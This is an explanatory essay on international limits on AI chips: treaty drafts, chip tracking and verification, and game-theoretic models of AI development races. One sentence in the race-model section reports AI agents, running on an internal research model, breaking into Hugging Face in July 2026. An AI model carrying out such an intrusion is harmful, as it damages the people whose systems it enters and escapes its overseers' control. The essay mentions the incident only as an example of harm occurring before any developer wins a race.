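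These duties apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft treaty defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplies the speed by the number of bits to get a score of 15,840 (990 × 16). A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast gets the same score, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed for a different number format.

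Owners can't escape the rule by dividing a cluster on paper. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one task. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would be over the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. Few hobbyists own that many, and 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which training runs would be banned. A lower limit would be safer but much harder to enforce. The researchers think authorities can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult.

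Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors can secure and monitor them, while smaller clusters might have to move into shared facilities that their owners use remotely. This is less drastic than it may seem, because many companies already rent computing power that way. But members would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

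### Who may buy chips, and who may buy the machines

Member states and firms within them may buy AI chips if the chips stay inside the monitoring system. But there is no presumption of approval for buying the machines that make chips. Under the draft agreement, every transfer of a machine needs consensus in the Executive Council, which considers whether the buyer might divert it or leave the agreement.

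The rule is stricter for machines because a fab can produce new chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few. Without the stricter rule, a state could join the agreement, import a whole chip industry under its protection, and then withdraw.

The rule covers transfers within a country as well as between countries. China could apparently veto the sale of an ASML machine to an American fab, and the United States could veto the sale of a Chinese-made machine to SMIC. No existing export control gives a country this kind of power over a rival's domestic factories. The limit would be shared, but both governments would have to give up a lot of control.

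Under the draft treaty, sales of AI chips and the machines to non-members are denied by default. Even advanced chips unrelated to AI need authorisation and tracking before a member may sell them to a non-member. The treaty defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28 nm process or better, which would include the main processors of modern phones and laptops. Staying outside could therefore disrupt a country's ordinary electronics trade, although the treaty doesn't forbid sales of non-AI chips to non-members.

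Companies in non-member states could still rent AI chips in member states over the internet, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. The If Anyone Builds It notes suggest that members could also cut off this access, and even access to finished AI models, if they needed to put more pressure on non-members.

To discourage withdrawal, the draft agreement requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal rules are hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but do not include these in the draft.

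A complete ban on new AI chips is the fallback if members can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. A ban would reduce the risk of diversion, but inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. The MIRI group prefers monitored production because a ban would also prevent harmless uses of new chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that if chips and fabs remain, as they propose, a country that breaks the agreement could restart quickly. If members dismantled both, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others far longer to respond. A ban therefore makes more sense the less members trust their ability to catch a violator in time.

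### Two agreements that start with allies

The two other main proposals are less strict and begin with a different group of countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries whose safety rules meet standards for the most advanced AI work. An international agency would help set those standards and check whether countries comply.

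Belfield expects this to develop in four steps from today's export controls:

1. Chipmakers and large buyers report every transfer to a registry. At a minimum, it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each company signs for the chips it receives. If some disappear, the last company to sign is responsible, and random audits check the records.
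3. New chips must have built-in security features. One would let the maker or a regulator switch a stolen chip off by refusing to renew its licence.
4. Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency's safety regime.

The second step gives companies a reason to police their own customers. A distributor that can be penalized for 500 missing chips will be more careful about the next buyer, and inspectors can impose the penalty without finding out where the chips went.

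*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three linked commitments: members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting them. They could share these benefits through cheap access to AI models, dedicated computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that sharing could backfire if a state collected chips and models and then left, so shared assets must be useful to the recipient without helping it to defect.

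| | MIRI draft agreement | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States and allied chip-making states | United States and democratic allies |
| What members give up | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored clusters | Looser safety rules, untracked chips, sales to states that fail the checks | Looser safety rules, some of the profit from AI |
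| What they get | Chips for permitted uses, and evidence that rivals have stopped | Continued access to the best chips | Access to chips and a share of AI's benefits |
| Who enforces | Joint inspectors, then sanctions, with force as a last resort | An international agency checks and members withhold chips | National regulators, with outside inspections, peer review and expulsion |
| Cap on chip output | Optional | None | None |

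The proposals by Belfield and O'Keefe would control who gets chips but not how many the fabs make. They could still reduce the temptation for members to cut safety, because all members would have to meet the same standards. But a member that complied fully could keep building ever larger systems.

These plans also leave China outside at first. Belfield argues that his is less hostile than current export controls because it lets China regain access by accepting verified safety rules. That is fair, but the offer is worth less to a country that makes its own chips. O'Keefe acknowledges that China would seriously weaken Chips for Peace if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. Huawei's growing output means that China has already made some progress towards such an industry.

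O'Keefe thinks that states are unlikely to let an international body regulate their AI companies directly, so he would leave most enforcement to national authorities. He adds that this works best when private companies build the most advanced AI. But a government would find it harder to police its own military project, and it might be lenient with a company that it regards as a national champion. The MIRI draft addresses this problem by placing American and Chinese inspectors at training sites in each other's countries, and both must approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

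### How exact must the count be?

If the world's fabs made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and the authorities could not account for 1% of them, 100,000 chips would be missing. Each can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. At an assumed 40% of full speed, the missing chips would together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. They would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

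That run would be 100 times larger than the draft agreement allows. An accounting system that is right about 99% of chips would thus fail badly. The same calculation for smaller losses gives:

| Share of a year's output missing | Chips missing | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
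| 0.001% | 100 | 79 years | 9.5 months |

To stop a hidden project from finishing a 10^26 FLOP run within a year, the authorities could lose track of at most about 7,900 chips, or 0.08% of the year's output. For a 10^24 FLOP run, the limit is about 80 chips, or eight in every million.

Chips are easier to count than many controlled materials because each is a separate object, worth tens of thousands of dollars, that can carry its own serial number. Losing fewer than one in a thousand between the fab and the first data centre seems achievable, but keeping the error at eight in a million through years of repairs, resales and breakdowns does not. Counting can plausibly prevent very large secret training runs, but enforcing the draft's lower limit also requires other kinds of evidence.

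Small losses also add up. If 0.1% of output goes missing every year, 30,000 chips are missing after three years, and they could finish the larger run in about three months. Missing chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in 11 days instead of nine and a half months. How accurately the regime must track chips therefore depends on how well the research restrictions slow these improvements.

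A missing chip may be part of a secret project, but it may also be lying broken in a warehouse, or the records may be wrong. Someone who wanted to train a large model would have to collect thousands of missing chips, connect them and supply them with power. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal a site of that size.

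The more worrying case is 10,000 chips spread across ten ordinary-looking buildings. The chips in each building would need less than a megawatt, and together they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under a year if the developers had good methods for training across separate sites. Inspectors may not be able to find a project like this from power records, so the regime would depend more on chip tracking and informants.

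*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. By that standard, verification must prevent a state that could otherwise have used 100,000 chips from hiding more than 1,000, which is 0.01% of a year's output in the example.

### Chips already sold

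The example assumes that the count begins with new chips, so even a perfect count would miss the millions of AI chips already in use, which no authority has tracked from the factory. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled advanced chips for 2024 alone. If each of those matched an H100, together they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks.

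Old chips could still be used to train a dangerous system once newer chips are faster and far more numerous, because the old ones can do as many calculations as before. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile the best chips, since each generation quickly becomes outdated. That is true for a company that has to stay ahead of its competitors, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to prevent any dangerous system from being trained.

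Their plan for finding existing chips starts with the largest sites. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend up to two years looking for the rest. These dates roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, which is 12 days for 1,000 chips and 117 days for 100. The researchers assume that each chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP a second after losses, somewhat faster than in the example above.

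The regime would track down chips mostly through ordinary police and tax work. Owners would have to report their chips, and investigators would compare the reports with several years of sales records from Nvidia, Huawei, server makers and distributors. They would also interview the technicians who build data centres and pose as buyers on the black market. Owners would be paid to hand over small clusters. It makes sense to pay even for broken chips, since somebody might otherwise repair them.

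This should work well against companies and individuals. A government that hides chips from other governments is much harder to catch, because it controls the police who would look for them. The other members would have to rely on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and samples of sales records. Even a secret state project would have had to buy its chips somewhere, which is one reason to start recording sales before there is a treaty. Each year of untracked sales adds to the chips that investigators will later have to find.

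### Checking where chips are

A registry records where chips should be. Inspectors can visit to check that the chips are there, or a trusted computer can query the chips remotely to check their location.

The second method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

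Belfield writes that a chip smuggled from Europe to China would respond a few microseconds late. Light travels only 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay would be tens of milliseconds, which is easier to detect than he suggests.

The location estimate is usually accurate only to the level of a country, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), although a server close to the chip can locate it far more precisely. Low precision lets an owner prove that a chip is in an allowed country without revealing the site of a sensitive data centre, but it also means that the method mainly catches smuggling across borders. If a government moved 10,000 chips from a declared building to a secret one 50 kilometres away, a distant server might not detect the move.

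A chip can also stop responding because it has failed, lost its connection or been moved to a secret cluster. A timing test doesn't show which of these happened, so someone has to visit the site.

A bigger weakness is that someone could extract the chip's secret key and install it in another device at the approved address. That device would give correct answers while the real chip worked elsewhere. H100s already contain such a key, but outsiders don't know how well it would withstand an attack by a major state. Protecting the key from the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time, is much harder than protecting it from a remote hacker.

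People disagree about how ready location verification is, partly because they have different opponents in mind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it proven and ready for use at scale without hardware changes. The Fund was endorsing a US bill that would require such checks on exported chips, so it had a reason to be optimistic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes a version that uses features already in advanced chips, which manufacturers could switch on by updating the chips' firmware (built-in software). This version may be good enough to catch commercial smugglers.

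Chips used to verify an agreement between the United States and China would have to resist tampering by governments. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress towards such chips, and expected the ideal solutions to need another two to five years. A quicker option is to add a small secure processor to each existing chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Somebody would have to find the chips before fitting the processors. So as of 2026, remote checks look usable as extra evidence but not as the foundation of a treaty.

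Physical inspection is slow and intrusive, but it can be used now because it needs no new technology. Inspectors visit a declared data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, and install cameras and seals to stop anyone removing chips between visits.

Inspectors can detect a large theft by checking a random sample of chips. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, checking 300 random slots gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. If only 10 are missing, inspectors need to check about 2,600 slots for the same chance. Belfield's view that random audits would probably catch diversion is reasonable for large losses, but repeated small thefts could go unnoticed for a long time.

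The draft treaty allows "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites. The suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials may search vehicles leaving the site. Each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year unless the council raises the limit. If a government had spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites, 20 inspections could find some of them, but only if the inspectors had good intelligence about where to go.

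Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are being used for. They can measure power use or rerun a sample of the owner's reported work. Limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips is simpler. With current techniques, training requires these groups to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections make training impractical but still allow the chips to answer questions. New training methods that need less communication would weaken this check. Under the draft agreement, if the CTB cannot tell whether a cluster is doing forbidden work, the owner must switch it off.

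## Would scarcer chips make competitors take fewer risks?

Even a regime that counted every chip would do little good if competitors with fewer chips still cut safety to win. Researchers have studied this choice with formal models that specify what each competitor wants and what it can do. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. In the payoff table for developers A and B, the only equilibrium is for both to cut safety.

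These models show what follows from certain assumptions, and the researchers chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the results are not empirical evidence. They still help identify what a chip limit would have to change. Most of them predict that fewer competitors make a race safer, but scarcer chips can make it safer or more dangerous.

### Close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

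Three other numbers describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- e is the enmity between them. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- μ is the highest possible capability. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions.

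Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own system more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

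and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, all that matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

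s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can afford complete safety.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams then take fewer risks, with s = c / (en − e + 1). The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the formulas for μ = 2.

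| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know their positions in it. A team without that knowledge has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, but a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to match.

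More teams usually increase the risk, but not always. With μ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The race model's weakest assumption is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on an internal research model, so a system can do harm before anyone has won the race. The race model also treats capability as a matter of luck. Developers get much of their capability by buying chips, so a model for chip policy needs to include their price.

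### When expensive compute helps and when it hurts

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute at a price r per unit. The developer uses X units to make its system safe and Y units to make it perform well:

performance: p = B × Y^β

safety: s = A × X^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how fast safety and performance improve with more compute. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, four times the compute gives twice the safety or performance.

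The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Capability has no effect on safety when θ = 0, but when θ = 2, doubling performance cuts safety to a quarter unless the developer spends more on safety.

Here s stands for odds. If s = 9, the odds are nine to one that the developer does not cause a disaster, which is a probability of 90%. In the basic version, either developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If σ is the probability that neither does, developer 1's expected payoff is

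σ × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X + Y)

The first term is the chance of winning a prize worth 1 in a world without a disaster. The second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is the cost of compute.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher price makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is smaller. If both developers halve their compute for safety and capability work, less safety work makes their systems more dangerous, but the systems are also less capable, which makes them easier to keep safe. The size of θ determines which effect is stronger.

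Consider two identical developers with α = β = 0.5 and d = 0, so that the dividing line is at θ = 1. Both start at s = 9, which gives an 81% chance of no disaster (0.9 × 0.9). Then the price of compute doubles. The paper does not include this example, but its equations give these results:

| | θ = 2 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for performance | Falls by 44% | Falls by 52% |
| Compute for safety | Falls by 56% | Falls by 46% |
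| Each developer's s | Rises from 9 to 10.6 | Falls from 9 to 8.0 |
| Chance of disaster | Falls from 19% to 16.5% | Rises from 19% to 21.1% |

At θ = 2, the loss of safety compute would by itself cut s by a third, but the drop in performance raises s by 77%. At θ = 0.5, the loss of safety compute would by itself cut s by 26%, and the drop in performance raises s by only 20%.

In the case where the higher price lowers the risk of disaster, the developers still cut their safety work more than their performance work. A regulator who looked only at their budgets would think the policy had made them careless.

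Rationing compute equally would have the same effect as doubling its price. The doubled price cuts each developer's total compute by about half, and a developer rationed to that amount would divide it the same way. In both cases, halving everyone's compute changes the risk of disaster by only two or three percentage points, although the size of the change depends on the starting numbers.

The answer depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, which favours scarcity. They also point to an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, which suggests a weaker conflict. GPT-6 Astra refused more forbidden cyber requests than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had also strengthened its protections, so the comparison can't settle the question. θ may be high for systems that work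 alone for long periods, because people can check less of what they do, but this is a guess.

The weakest assumption, at least for chip policy, is that developers buy only compute. Real developers could respond to expensive chips by hiring more researchers to find better algorithms. Performance would then fall less than the model predicts, and scarcity would bring less benefit at high θ. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers rather than proving them mathematically.

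### When restraint does harm

Forcing developers to be careful can also do more harm than good. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this happens. In its model, developers copy whoever seems to be doing well rather than calculating the best move, so successful behaviour spreads.

A developer that takes every precaution needs W rounds to finish the race, and the precautions cost it c per round. A developer that skips them moves v times as fast (s in the paper), but with probability p it has a setback and loses everything it has earned. The developers split a small income b each round according to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize B, and developers that tie share it. Inspectors may catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round. A third kind of developer takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's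 last move.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income earned along the way. With v = 1.5 and a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, two safe developers average 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so they would average 75 each without setbacks. The table includes the risk of setbacks and leaves out the small amounts b and c.

| Chance of a setback, p | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Better for both | What spreads |
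|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | Safe |

A safe developer gets no prize against an unsafe one. Even at p = 90%, a developer facing an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe too, because it gets 7.5 instead of nothing. But if half of all rivals are safe, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one about 11, so more developers choose to be safe.

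In general, safety is better for both when

p > 1 − 1/v

and it spreads by copying only when

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

With v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. A rule that restrains unsafe developers helps when p is between the two. Above 78%, developers choose safety without a rule. Below 33%, the rule does harm, because it leaves each developer with a payoff of 50, while two unsafe developers would average between 50 and 75 each, depending on p.

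In a long race, developers can instead take too few risks. The prize is so distant that their choices depend on income per round. Suppose b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5, the chance of a setback is 40% and inspectors catch unsafe developers 30% of the time. Two safe developers would earn 1.00 each per round, while two unsafe ones would earn 1.09 each. Safe behaviour still spreads, because safe developers earn more against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage more risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less.

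That advice depends on the model's weakest assumption, that a setback never hurts the public. In the basic version it hurts only the developer that took the risk, and in an extended version it can also hurt other developers. The 10 points lost through restraint at p = 20% may matter if the danger is a failed product, but they matter much less if it is a 20% chance of a catastrophe for everyone else. The findings about harmful restraint therefore carry little weight for the systems that a chip limit is meant to prevent, though they are a fair warning against applying the same rules to all AI.

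The journal version of *To Regulate or Not* adds that merely believing in a race can start one. If that is right, governments that justify a chip limit by talking about a race could make the race worse before the limit takes effect.

### Fewer competitors

A production limit could push out smaller developers by leaving them unable to buy enough chips to compete. In most of the models, having fewer competitors reduces risk-taking. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, five developers choose safety on their own only if the chance of a setback is above 94%, compared with 78% for two. If the chance were 85%, going from five developers to two would therefore lead the remaining two to choose safety without any rule requiring it.

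A later model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reaches a similar result. Its labs share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan adjusted the model so that three labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

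| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all three labs | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row sets the share of compute that every lab may spend on making its systems more capable. It achieves far more than removing a competitor does, because it removes the reason to hurry. A racing lab gains from being early but considers only its own share of the danger. It would accept another month's delay only if that removed 33 times as much danger as a month's delay must remove under the common rule.

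Gan assumes that when one lab leaves, the others keep the same amount of compute. Under a production cap, the remaining labs could buy the chips the departing lab no longer needed, which would make them faster and offset part of the benefit of its exit. However, Gan also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry's resources are fixed, as they would be under a cap. In that model too, dividing the resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed.

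If a limit on chips left only one American and one Chinese project, the two would still be in a race, with a lot of enmity between them. In the table based on Armstrong and colleagues, two such teams that know each other's strength have a 42% chance of disaster.

### A slower race

Scarce chips slow everyone down, which could reduce the reward for skipping precautions. Suppose a project takes 12 months, four of which are safety tests. A developer that skips the tests finishes in eight months, making it 1.5 times as fast (v = 1.5). If a chip shortage stretches the other work from eight months to 20, skipping the tests saves four months out of 24, and v falls to 1.2. In the model of Han and colleagues, developers would then choose safety on their own when the chance of a setback is above 72%, instead of 78%. This improvement is small, and it disappears if the tests need the same scarce chips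 and slow down in the same proportion.

Making the race longer could also move it from the short kind to the long kind, in which safe behaviour usually wins, but the delay would have to be enormous. If the race doubles from 100 rounds to 200, the prize is still worth 50 per round, compared with an income of 4.

Gan doesn't model a production limit, but the equations allow a rough estimate. In the baseline, compute doubles every six months. If compute stayed at its starting level and labs still used half of it to improve capabilities, the race would take about 32 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 63%. Under a shared rule that cut the portion of compute used for capabilities to 7.7%, the race would take slightly less time, 30 months, but the chance of catastrophe would fall further, to 47%.

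The rule does better because freezing compute slows the race most near the end, when growth in compute would have helped most and the systems are most dangerous. The second half of the rise in capability takes nearly eight months with frozen compute and about four under the rule, so the freeze leaves labs running dangerous systems for longer. In this model, limiting chips is therefore a poor substitute for limiting what developers do with them.

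Even 63% may be too optimistic, since it is calculated as if safety researchers would learn just as fast with fewer chips. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two equal rivals, also treats the speed of safety learning as given and lists this as a limitation.

### Who is ahead, and by how much?

A limit on chips could freeze the leader's advantage, widen it or remove it, depending on who gets the chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's level of precaution satisfies s ≤ Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams, so a wider lead leaves more room for precautions. Equal rations would make the competitors more alike, which lowers both Δ and μ, the range of possible capabilities. As μ approaches zero, no team takes any precautions. Equal rations therefore produce the most dangerous race in this model, unless the agreement also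 controls how the chips are used.

A lead has to be large to reduce the risk. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, one developer gets cheaper compute. A large enough discount brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%, provided that a disaster would badly harm the developers. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. But a small discount can increase the danger. Even a discount for the developer that fears a disaster more can make things worse, because its less worried rival then cuts corners on safety to keep up. These results are more relevant to export controls than to a shared limit.

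A lead also affects the two sides differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a leading country and a lagging one each choose between racing and a moratorium. If both pause, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/u))

where Δ is its lead, u is the uncertainty about the technology and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/u), where s is the safety level of a racing country. The paper uses s = 0.85. With an illustrative u of 0.15, racing multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

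| | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance if it alone races | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, when tied | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Leader, with Δ = 0.3 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Laggard, with Δ = 0.3 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

When one country leads, both gain less from racing than they would if they were tied, but the laggard still gains twice as much as the leader. Under an agreement that freezes the lead, the laggard would therefore need the closest monitoring. The paper argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, so the gain from racing need not outweigh the danger.

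### What a registry would reveal

With a chip registry, each side knows how much computing capacity the other has. According to Armstrong and colleagues, that could make a close race more dangerous. Later researchers mostly disagree. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing capabilities reduces risk except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or race, and Gan notes that restraint is harder to sustain in this model when capabilities are hidden.

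In Gan's own model of competing labs, complete openness about research eliminates the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. A registry would not have this effect, because it reveals the number of chips, not what developers have learned with them. Immediate publication would also help any rival outside the agreement.

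Much of the disagreement comes from what competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can respond only by taking more or fewer risks. Members of an agreement could also use a registry to prove that they are complying and to catch those that are not. A registry without a limit might therefore intensify a close race, but enforcing a limit would require a registry. This is a reason to be careful about introducing reporting before a limit.

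### The advantage of acting early

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how good the monitoring has to be. Two countries agree to stop improving their AI systems and to continue only with safety research. In an illustrative example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes its work and the cheat ends up in the open race. With a probability q of getting caught in time, cheating is worth

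q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which is no more than 2.5 once q reaches 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being sure to find it. But if a country cheats anyway, it still has a 68% chance of success, which is a lot if the system it builds is dangerous.

"In time" means before a follower that cheats on the pause catches up with the leader, which has stopped advancing. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so it would catch up faster if it started cheating later. If it started two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

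Faster cheating requires more intensive monitoring. In this example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months, so the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last 31.8 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader from the start, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is another argument against equal rations, unless inspection is cheap.

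A production limit would address the cause of this problem. If neither side's compute grew, a secret advance in the third year would take about as long as one in the first, apart from the effects of better algorithms and hidden chips. A chip limit may do little on its own to calm a race, but it could give one side time to respond when the other breaks an agreement. This is probably the strongest argument from the models for regulating production as well as use.

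That time is most useful if the agreement starts before systems are far beyond what people can make safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the level of capability that is safe rises at a steady rate, and firms are in danger whenever they exceed it. Two equally capable firms both pause if they are only slightly above the safe level, but they race if they are far above it. A likely reason is that the danger rises less steeply the further a firm is above the safe level, so a firm that is already far above it adds little risk by going further.

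In that model, faster safety progress makes a pause more likely. A chip limit could have a similar effect if it slowed capabilities more than safety research. But the firms may still race when safety improves almost as fast as they can advance capabilities.

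## Can a limit work before anyone knows which systems are dangerous?

An early limit has to begin before people know which AI systems will cause harm. *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes this problem. While a technology is new, governments can still control it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to limit their emissions.

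Collingridge didn't think the problem was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. He studied nuclear power, high-rise buildings, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found several signs that a technology is hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, costs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure.

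Decisions about advanced chipmaking capacity are hard to reverse. A leading-edge fab takes years to build, costs billions of dollars and needs machines that only one company makes. States that allow rapid expansion and later regret it will face a huge stock of chips and an industry that wants to keep selling them, while those that close their fabs will need years to rebuild if they change their minds. A cap that keeps fabs running is easier to correct than either rapid expansion or closure.

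Governments have managed some risks they understood poorly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of regulation, counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes. Nobody could work out every way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, skilled organisations ran them, and almost everyone wanted strict safety rules. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed them under tighter laboratory rules after experts had assessed the danger.

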